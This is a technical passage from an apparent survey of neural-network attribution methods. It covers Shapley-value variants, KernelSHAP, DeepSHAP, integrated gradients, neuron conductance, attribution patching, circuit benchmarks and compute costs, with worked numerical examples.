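*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. Interventional scores are "true to the model" because they credit only features that the model uses, while conditional scores are "true to the data" because they spread credit over features that carry the same information.

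To illustrate explanations of the model itself, they trained one on data from a lending website to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional score and by conditional score, then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional scores gave some credit to features the model barely used. The test favours the interventional version, since it changes each feature without adjusting the others. A real applicant who raises their income may change several other features too.

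Chen and colleagues use a biology example to illustrate explaining the data. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, so its weights can miss genes that matter. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. The interventional scores also reflected the correlations better when the sparse model was replaced with a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes.

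Conditional credit for unused features can also help in checking for bias. A model trained on health survey data from 25,535 people predicted death within five years without using body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features such as waist size. It could similarly reveal that a model indirectly relies on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, but it could also lead an auditor to think that the model uses the feature directly.

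The conditional version can misrepresent the direction of a feature's effect. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives the example of f = 100x₁ + x₂, where the only inputs, all equally common, are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but x₂ gets a score of 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). The score is higher at x₂ = 0 because, in this data, x₂ = 0 occurs only with x₁ = 1 and so indicates a high output.

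It also needs an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Using the training data directly can fail badly. If a patient's exact age, weight and blood pressure are each unique in the data, then fixing any one of them leaves only that patient. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, so after averaging over the orders every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does. In an experiment on diabetes data, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* reduced the problem by counting patients with similar values as matches, but the scores then depended on how similar the values had to be.

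*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* concludes that each version has its own serious problems. A later paper, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), proposes splitting each score into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. This seems better than a single number when the features are strongly related, although it gives the user twice as many numbers to interpret.

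The baseline version needs no estimated distribution, and the user can choose a baseline that suits the question. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero and attributes the decision to features the applicant can change. This version still mixes values from two inputs, so it too can create impossible combinations.

Readers can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version a study used. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard, while Marzouk and colleagues note that two popular algorithms, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (for decision trees), typically compute the interventional one. The interventional or baseline version is the better default for checking what a network computes, as long as the user remembers that part of the score may come from inputs that never occur.

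### KernelSHAP: fitting a line to coalitions

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, and exact scores are computationally hard for neural networks even in the baseline version. KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of coalitions and treats the network as a black box. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, set out the steps:

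1. Draw a sample of coalitions, always including the empty one and the full one.
2. For each coalition, keep its features at their real values, fill in the others from several reference inputs, run the model and average the outputs. This estimates v(S).
3. Give each coalition a weight that depends on its size.
4. Fit the additive model g to the values by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the estimated scores.

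The weight of a coalition with |S| of n features is:

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they are the most informative about single features, showing what one does alone or what it adds when nearly all the others are present. The sampling also favours these coalitions.

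The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. Software uses a very large number instead, such as a million. This forces the fitted model to match the output for both coalitions, so the scores are complete.

For f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃, all six coalitions between the empty and the full one have the same weight, 1/3. Their values are:

| Coalition | Value | Prediction from scores (2, ½, ½) |
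|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | ½ |
| x₃ | 0 | ½ |
| x₁, x₂ | 2 | 2½ |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | 2½ |
| x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 |

The best fit is exactly the Shapley value, even though it misses four of the six values by ½. No additive model can match all six, because x₂ and x₃ interact.

With fewer coalitions, the answer depends on the draw. If the sample contains only the three single features besides the empty and full coalitions, the fit gives (2⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The sample that Pelegrina and colleagues use to illustrate the method contains {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, and happens to give the exact scores. In matrix form, the solution is

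φ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀW v

where each row of Z marks which features are in a coalition (after a leading 1 for φ₀), W holds the weights and v the values. Everything in front of v depends only on the sampled coalitions, so the user can compute it once and reuse it for other inputs.

LIME also fits a weighted linear model, but its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, and its scores are not in general Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that give the Shapley value when the fit includes every coalition. KernelSHAP has sampling error from both the coalitions and the reference inputs, and it usually estimates the interventional version of the Shapley value.

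The error can be large enough to change rankings. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared rankings from the public SHAP software with exact ones for 3,200 inputs to small decision trees. Only 3.5% matched completely, and 70% had at most eight pairs of features in the wrong order. A complete match is a strict requirement, since swapping two features with nearly equal scores counts as an error. Even so, these models had few features, and the software and the exact calculation used the same input distribution.

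### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP: borrowing the backward pass

DeepSHAP uses the network's internal structure to avoid running it on many coalitions. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that works with changes from a reference input. For each operation in the network, DeepLIFT computes a *multiplier*, the change in the operation's output divided by the change in its input. It then multiplies these back through the layers, as an ordinary backward pass multiplies slopes.

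The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows the advantage of multipliers over slopes. Between the reference x = 0 and the input x = 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is −1/−2 = ½. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so x also has a multiplier of ½. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in f, whereas the slope at x = 2 is zero.

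DeepSHAP defines the multipliers through Shapley values. It computes exact Shapley values for linear layers, max-pooling and activation functions with one input, where they are easy to compute, and chains them together. Lundberg and Lee present the result as an approximation of SHAP values that assumes the features are independent and the network behaves linearly.

The chaining causes the error because the Shapley values of the parts don't generally combine into the Shapley value of the whole. As with AttnLRP, the scores for x₁x₂x₃ depend on which pair the network multiplies first. At (1, 1, 1), *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives the DeepSHAP scores as (¼, ¼, ½) or (½, ¼, ¼), while each feature's Shapley value is ⅓.

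GradientSHAP is closer to IG. It draws a random reference input and a random point on the line between the reference and the real input. It multiplies each feature's slope at that point by the feature's change from the reference, and averages the results over many draws. This is a sampled version of expected gradients, so with more draws it approaches IG averaged over the references.

That average equals the interventional Shapley value for a linear model and for a simple product such as x₁x₂, but not in general. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a reference of zeros, GradientSHAP approaches the IG scores of 2/3 and 1/3, however many draws it uses. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output stays at zero unless both features are present. Despite its name, GradientSHAP is better understood as a way to compute IG with several baselines.

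### Can an irrelevant feature score highest?

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They use a strict logical definition of relevance, based on sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature would end the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

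Their example is a classifier that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. The values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee this, so x₃ is irrelevant. If all inputs are equally likely, however, the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8. x₃ gets some credit because learning that it is 1 raises the average output when x₁ is not yet known.

In that case the irrelevant feature at least has the smallest score. A function of two features can reverse the order:

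| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x₁ = 1 alone guarantees it. The average output over all four inputs is 1.5. Adding x₁ first lowers the average to 1, and adding x₂ then changes nothing. Adding x₂ first lowers the average to 0.5, and adding x₁ then raises it to 1. The changes for x₁, −½ and ½, average to 0, and those for x₂, 0 and −1, average to −½. SHAP therefore gives x₁ a score of 0 even though x₁ alone determines the prediction, and gives a nonzero score to x₂, which is irrelevant to it.

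Switching to a baseline doesn't help here. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the scores are −1 and −2, so x₂ still ranks first.

Later papers extended the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes/no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest absolute score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples with numerical predictions, including models whose output can't jump when the input changes slightly, so the problem doesn't depend on the abrupt switches in the small examples.

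*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the failures entirely to the value function, so it keeps the Shapley value and changes that function. It points to the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures voting power when a coalition either wins or loses. The same idea works for predictions if a coalition of features gets a value of 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 when it doesn't. In the table above, {x₁} guarantees the prediction and {x₂} doesn't, so the scores of x₁ and x₂ become 1 and 0.

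With this repair, nearly every pixel in a photograph may count as relevant, because hardly any small set of pixels guarantees the label whatever the other pixels are. The new scores also no longer add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

SHAP's defenders could also reject relevance as the standard. Relevance is about which features guarantee this prediction, while SHAP explains why the output differs from the average, and knowing x₂ does change what we should expect before we know x₁. I find this a convincing defence of how SHAP values are calculated, but a less convincing one of how people use them.

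Users tend to take a large score as a sign that the feature mattered to that particular decision, and in these examples they would be wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that such cases exist by searching systematically through functions of three and four yes/no features, but their search does not establish how common the cases are in trained networks.

### One function, several answers

The function min(x₁, x₂) illustrates how the methods differ. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3).

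| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value (baseline version) | ½ | ½ |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | 0 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule, network computes x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 0 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule, network computes x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSHAP, either of these networks | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSHAP, network computes −max(−x₁, −x₂) by max-pooling | ½ | ½ |

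Along IG's straight-line path, x₁ is always smaller than x₂, so only the gradient with respect to x₁ contributes. The Shapley value instead switches each feature from 0 to its full value in one step. Adding either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, and adding the second raises it to 1. Averaged over both orders, each feature receives 1/2.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, concede that the choice between the two results is somewhat subjective. IG identifies the feature that limits the output, which helps someone who wants to raise the output. The Shapley value reflects that both features are needed to produce the output. LRP and DeepSHAP can give either kind of result, depending on the rule or on how the network computes the minimum.

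*The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives the wrong Shapley values for the same function at (5, 1). It reports 2.5 and −1.5, but its own definition gives ½ and ½. Its other comparison, for (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), is correct and shows a milder disagreement between IG and the Shapley value. IG gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, and the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

On real models, the methods often rank features differently as well as giving them different scores. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they deal with such conflicts, they often relied on ad hoc rules of thumb.

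When methods disagree, it is better to find out why. Two methods may measure contributions against different references, and rerunning them with the same reference may remove the conflict. If one method relies on sampling, more samples may bring the scores closer together. Any remaining difference comes from how the methods define a feature's contribution, as with the minimum, and the user has to decide which definition fits the question. Taking a vote among methods is risky because methods with a common design can agree for that reason alone.

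To make such checks possible, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They want studies to state both the scores and the assumptions behind them, including the value function and the reference. A reader of a SHAP study needs to know at least how it defined an "absent" feature, which inputs it used as references, and which algorithm produced the estimates.

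## Giving credit to neurons and other internal parts

Attribution methods can also divide the credit for an output among parts inside the network, such as single neurons or *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a transformer layer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) hope this will reveal steps in a language model's computation that don't appear in the text it produces.

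LRP already computes relevance scores for neurons on its way back to the input. In the small network used earlier, the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ received relevances of 3 and 1 before LRP passed them on to the features, so a user who only wants neuron scores can stop there. IG and Shapley values need some adapting to score neurons.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the *conductance* of a hidden neuron as the part of the IG integral that flows through it. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to a feature is a sum with one term for each neuron in a layer. Conductance keeps only the term for one neuron, h:

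Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The terms for all neurons in a layer add up to the full slope, so their conductances add up to f(x) − f(x′). Conductance therefore satisfies completeness in each layer.

The original program needed extra gradient operations and scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that a simpler method gives the same number. It moves the input from the baseline in small steps, multiplies each change in h by the slope of the output with respect to h, and adds up the products.

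For example, take a network with one feature, x = 2, and a baseline of 0:

- h₁ = x = 2
- h₂ = 2·ReLU(x − 1) = 2
- f = min(h₁ + h₂, 2) = 2

As x rises from 0 to 1, only h₁ grows, and it adds 1 to the output. Between x = 1 and x = 4/3, h₁ adds another 1/3 and h₂ adds 2/3. The output is then at its cap of 2, so neither adds more. The conductances are 4/3 for h₁ and 2/3 for h₂.

| Method | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ |
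|---|---|---|
| Slope times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| IG on a straight line between hidden activations | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value with neurons as players | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |

The method in the third row treats the hidden layer as the input and follows a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 2). That line passes through (1, 1), which no value of x produces. Conductance avoids such states because it uses only activations that occur as x changes. For images and text, however, the inputs along the path may be unnatural.

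For Shapley values, a coalition is a set of neurons or attention heads that keep their real activations while the others take baseline values. If the output is 0 when two neurons are both at baseline and 2 when either or both keep their real activations, each neuron gets a score of 1. Whole networks have far too many neurons to compute exact Shapley values.

The methods also differ in how they divide credit across layers. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through neuron a and then neuron b, and each copies it unchanged. LRP and conductance give both neurons a score of 1, because they distribute the whole output over each layer. Adding scores across layers would therefore count the same credit twice. If a and b are players in the same Shapley game, each gets ½, because the signal reaches the output only if both pass it on.

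Methods that give credit to internal parts also need a baseline. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied IG separately to the attention and MLP blocks of each BERT layer and checked whether the combined scores matched IG for the whole layer. How well they matched depended mostly on the baseline for the attention block.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 *filters*, groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the predicted label after 3.7 removals on average, and only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten. Slope times activation correlated more strongly with the effect of removing a single filter (0.92) than conductance did (0.79). The researchers had expected this, since removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope. Conductance was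 better for finding filters that identify a class, and new classifiers using five filters chosen by conductance reached 69% accuracy, against 57% with five chosen by slope times activation.

### Patching one part at a time

Setting a neuron to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Activation patching* instead replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input, then runs the rest of the network again.

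*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a common test sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a bottle of milk. The sentence stops just before the recipient's name, and a good model continues with "Mary". In the *corrupted* version, a third name such as "Sally" replaces the second "John", so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. To test one attention head, the researcher copies its output from the corrupted run into the original run and records how far the logit of "Mary" falls relative to the logit of "John".

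Each test needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP blocks, so testing them all is slow even in a small model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (slope of the output with respect to a)

Here a is the part's original activation and a′ is its activation on the corrupted input. The calculation takes one forward pass on each input and one backward pass. It is gradient-times-input with a′ as the baseline and the sign reversed.

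### How saturation spoils the estimate

Attribution patching has the same saturation problem that IG was designed to solve. In the earlier example of a saturated function, now written as min(h, 1), let h = 2 on the original input. Attribution patching predicts that changing h has no effect, but patching in a corrupted value of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the slopes at several points between the corrupted and the original input. They found that five points were enough in practice. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the slope with a coefficient from LRP. For an activation function, this coefficient is the ratio of output to input, which here is ½. The table applies both remedies to the example.

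| Method | h changes from 2 to 0 | h changes from 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (true effect) | −1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, exact average | −1 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, five points | −0.8 | 0 |
| RelP | −1 | −0.5 |

RelP needs no extra points, but the ratio is exact only for a change to zero.

EAP-IG has a different weakness, which is that it moves the whole input at once, so all the internal parts change together, whereas activation patching changes only one. In the example with two neurons, the average slope is 2/3 for each neuron, so with x = 0 as the corrupted input EAP-IG predicts an effect of −4/3 for each. The true effect of patching either one is zero, because the other still brings the output to its cap. Plain attribution patching correctly predicts zero for each neuron, but someone who relied on those predictions would discard both and lose the whole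 output.

Researchers mostly use attribution scores to find a *circuit*, a small set of parts and connections that is enough for a task. A circuit is faithful if the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted values. Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on six tasks. On subject-verb agreement, circuits from plain attribution patching failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, partly because the method missed an essential link from the input to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG found. But on the task with Mary and John, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while activation patching quickly passed 80%.

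EAP-IG's scores correlated with the true patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, and plain attribution patching's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the connections was further from the true ranking. It was better at ranking the few dozen most important connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. The *residual stream* is the running total to which each attention and MLP block adds its output.

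| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP improves greatly on attribution patching for MLP blocks in the GPT-2 models. On Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, it still beats attribution patching everywhere, but its correlations are too low for it to replace exact patching. The user also has to choose suitable LRP rules for each type of model.

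### A common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares such methods on four language models and four tasks. Each method ranks the model's connections. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, gives the rest their corrupted values, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, where 1 means all of it. It repeats this for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the connections to the whole model.

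The benchmark reports two scores. CMD is the average distance of the preference from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. CPR is the average preference, so higher is better, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer. The table shows some of the CMD scores.

| Task and model | Random | Activation patching | Attribution patching | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
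| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | not tested | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average. It beat plain attribution patching on CPR in all eleven combinations of task and model, but on CMD it was better in four, worse in three and tied in four.

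The poor results for activation patching on Qwen are surprising, because it measures exactly what the other methods estimate. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is so slow, but they also see a more basic limitation in testing each connection separately, since the individual effects may not predict what happens when many connections change together. The two neurons that can each compensate for the loss of the other are a simple example.

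Later entries improved on these results by making the scores more stable. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that averaging several attribution methods with a slower learned one raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Another team dropped connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training examples, and also used better ways of selecting connections. Its CMD scores were among the best, but for Llama on multiple choice its CMD was worse than that of EAP-IG (0.45 against 0.14).

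### Correcting the estimates

Work in 2026 has looked more closely at where attribution patching goes wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched part. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the slope changes:

corrected effect = slope · δ + ½ · curvature · δ²

Here δ is the change in a single activation. (For a part with many activations, a matrix of curvatures replaces the single number.) If the output is a² and a changes from 1 to 3, the slope term gives a rise of 4 and the curvature term adds another 4, for the correct total of 8. The curvature has to come from the whole remaining network. Using only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function produced an error above 750%, worse than making no correction.

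A correction that is large relative to the first estimate also suggests that the first estimate is unreliable, as in the example, where both are 4 and the ratio is 1. Zhang and Wang suggest scoring every part with a method that takes little compute, then correcting only those with a high ratio. For large changes they split δ into several steps, and using five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. A single correction can still fail in a flat region. At h = 2, the function min(h, 1) has no slope or curvature, so the corrected estimate is still zero.

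Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors for many parts have the same sign on a given prompt, so a small sample of exact patches is enough to correct the rest. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates.

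All these methods need a corrupted input that matches the original word for word, which is hard to construct for ordinary text. Layer-wise Target Propagation, which Jantsch and colleagues tested on input tokens, doesn't need one. It also scores every attention head and MLP neuron in one forward and one backward pass. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on the Mary and John task, its scores correlated at 0.80 with those from activation patching, and the two methods agreed on 14 of the top 20 heads. In a test that removed or restored the top-ranked parts, it beat attribution patching at completing facts (123.5 against 81.4). On the Mary and John task it led only narrowly (86.9 against 84.4), and ranking the heads by the size of their activations did better than both (92.9).

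### Attribution graphs

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also trace credit through *learned features*. These are patterns of activity inside the model, unlike the input features of earlier sections. A separate network learns to represent each layer's activity as a combination of a few such patterns. One type, the *sparse autoencoder*, takes in a layer's activity and reconstructs it. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes another type, the *transcoder*, which predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so researchers can follow credit through the block from one learned feature to another.

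Researchers at Anthropic used transcoders in 2025 to draw *attribution graphs*, a technique known as circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version of it for a model that takes both text and images. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the learned features active at each layer and token, and the output logits. The credit on an edge from source s to target t is:

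credit from s to t = (activation of s) · (weight from s to t)

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If a learned feature for Dallas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature for Texas, the edge between them has a value of 2 × 1.5 = 3. If another feature has an activation of 1 and a weight of −1 to the Texas feature, its edge has a value of −1. Together, the two edges contribute 2 to the Texas feature's input.

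This addition works because the method replaces the model with a version that is linear around the prompt. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes, this version holds the attention weights fixed, just as CP-LRP does. The graph can therefore show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended where it did.

The transcoder's errors also have no interpretation. If an MLP block outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4, the remaining 1 goes into an *error node*, which still passes credit on. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error nodes from circuits of learned features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, performance fell severely if the errors came from the residual stream, but less if they came from the MLP or attention blocks. Researchers also prune weak edges and usually interpret the remaining nodes by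 hand, so the result depends partly on their choices.

A graph applies to only one prompt because the attention weights and the set of active features come from that prompt. A different question about Texas could activate other features and give different weights to the edges between them.

Arora and colleagues question whether learned features are necessary. Earlier results strongly favoured them, since about 100 learned features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues got much smaller neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring MLP neurons directly after the activation function, before the block mixes them into its output, and by scoring them with RelP instead of IG. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's performance on the task. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error,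 since they are part of the original model. In a separate test in *MIB*, learned features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons for locating known variables, such as the digit carried in an addition.

### What a high neuron score means

A high score shows that a neuron carried credit on one input, under one method and one baseline, but not what the neuron represents. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a filter with high conductance for several photographs with different labels. They checked which pixels its credit came from in each photograph and worked out that the filter responds to glare. Arora and colleagues used prompts about state capitals to find small groups of neurons that seemed to link a city to its state. When they changed the activity of those neurons, the model's answers changed too, which is much better evidence for the interpretation than a high score.

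A high score also doesn't show that removing the neuron would change the output. In the two-neuron example, h₁ has a conductance of 4/3, but removing it changes nothing. Completeness guarantees only that the scores in a layer add up to the effect of resetting the whole layer to its baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues tested smaller groups in a classifier of handwritten digits by resetting the 10% of neurons that had changed most from the baseline. The sum of the neurons' scores often differed from the actual change in output. DeepLIFT's default rules had a 43% smaller error than conductance in one layer and an 8% smaller error in another, even though DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance.

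*reward-lens* (2026) gives an example from a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. For one pair of answers, the MLP blocks in the last three of the 32 layers had the highest attribution of any parts, yet patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP block had by far the largest effect, although its attribution was unremarkable. The attribution measured only what each part added directly to the final score, while the early blocks affected it mainly through later layers.

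## What each method costs as networks and inputs grow

The compute an attribution needs is that of one pass through the network times the number of passes. With any method, each pass takes more compute in a larger network. The number of passes depends on the method and, for SHAP, on the number of features.

LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. IG needs a forward and a backward pass for each step along its path, usually 20 to 300 steps in the paper that introduced it. Exact Shapley values need the model's output for all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, while KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of coalitions.

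### The bill for one prediction

The table assumes a language model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one output token to explain, a single baseline and a chip that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, or 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6×10¹³ in total. A backward pass to the inputs takes about the same number. For KernelSHAP, the public SHAP software samples 2n + 2,048 coalitions by default, where n is the number of tokens, so this prompt needs 4,048.

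| Method | Passes | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3×10¹³ | 0.08 seconds |
| IG, 100 steps | 100 forward, 100 backward | 3×10¹⁵ | 8 seconds |
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 forward | 1.6×10¹⁶ | 40 seconds |
| KernelSHAP | 4,048 forward | 6×10¹⁶ | 2.7 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forward | 10³¹⁴ | 10²⁹² years |

These counts leave out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, the comparisons add only about 3% to the computation at 1,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens they would take more than three times as much computation as everything else, so for very long inputs the computation per pass grows faster than the length of the text.

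Doubling the size of the network doubles the computation in every row and leaves the ratios unchanged. Doubling the prompt to 2,000 tokens doubles the computation for LRP and IG, triples it for KernelSHAP at its default setting, and squares the number of coalitions for exact Shapley values.

Anyone who can run a large network with a backward pass can also run LRP on it. IG takes a hundred times as much compute, which is negligible for one decision but substantial for a million. Exact SHAP is impractical, mainly because of the number of features. Going through every coalition of 1,000 tokens would be infeasible even with a fairly small network. The label "SHAP" also covers DeepSHAP, which needs only about one forward and one backward pass per reference input.

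The order in the table can also change. For some language models, IG's sum takes about 500 steps to converge, so averaging over 100 baselines would take 50,000 gradient calculations, or 1.6×10¹⁸ operations. This is 25 times the figure for KernelSHAP in the table, though KernelSHAP would also need 100 times as many operations with 100 reference inputs.

Long answers also change which method needs the most computation, because every output token has its own attributions. For a 500-token answer, LRP needs a separate backward pass for each output token, about 10¹⁶ operations in all, and IG with 100 steps needs about 10¹⁸. KernelSHAP can reuse its coalitions, since one forward pass with part of the prompt removed shows the effect on all 500 output tokens. Its total rises only to about 10¹⁷, a tenth of IG's. If attributions for the answer as a whole are enough, LRP and IG can start from the sum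 of the 500 log-probabilities and need no more backward passes than for a single token.

### Memory and measured speed

A forward pass can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs many of them again, so the software must keep them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that means storing roughly 80,000 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, this takes about 5 GB for 1,000 tokens and 50 GB for 10,000, on top of 16 GB for the weights. The software can instead store only the input to each layer and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This needs less than half a gigabyte for 1,000 tokens but adds the computation of one more forward pass.

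Operation counts also hide differences in how well the software uses the hardware. Lee and Millan Arias timed several methods on a vision transformer:

| Method | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 59.9 | 2.1 GB |
| DynamicLRP | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| AttnLRP | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| GradientSHAP | 3.3 | 8.6 GB |
| IG | not measurable | over 12 GB |

The two LRP programs ran six to ten times slower than gradient-times-input, although all three need one forward and one backward pass. On the older image classifier VGG16, LRP was five to seven times slower than the plain gradient. LRP is probably slower partly because chip makers and software developers have spent years speeding up the calculation of gradients, which all training depends on. The 0.08 seconds in the first table is therefore too low for LRP, but even ten times that is well below the figure for IG.

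IG ran out of memory in this test, probably because the software processed many steps at once. If it processes them one at a time, peak memory use is about the same as for gradient-times-input.

DynamicLRP also has to recompute missing values, but Lee and Millan Arias prove that this takes at most on the order of another forward pass. The steps are the same each time for a given model, so the program can save them after the first run.

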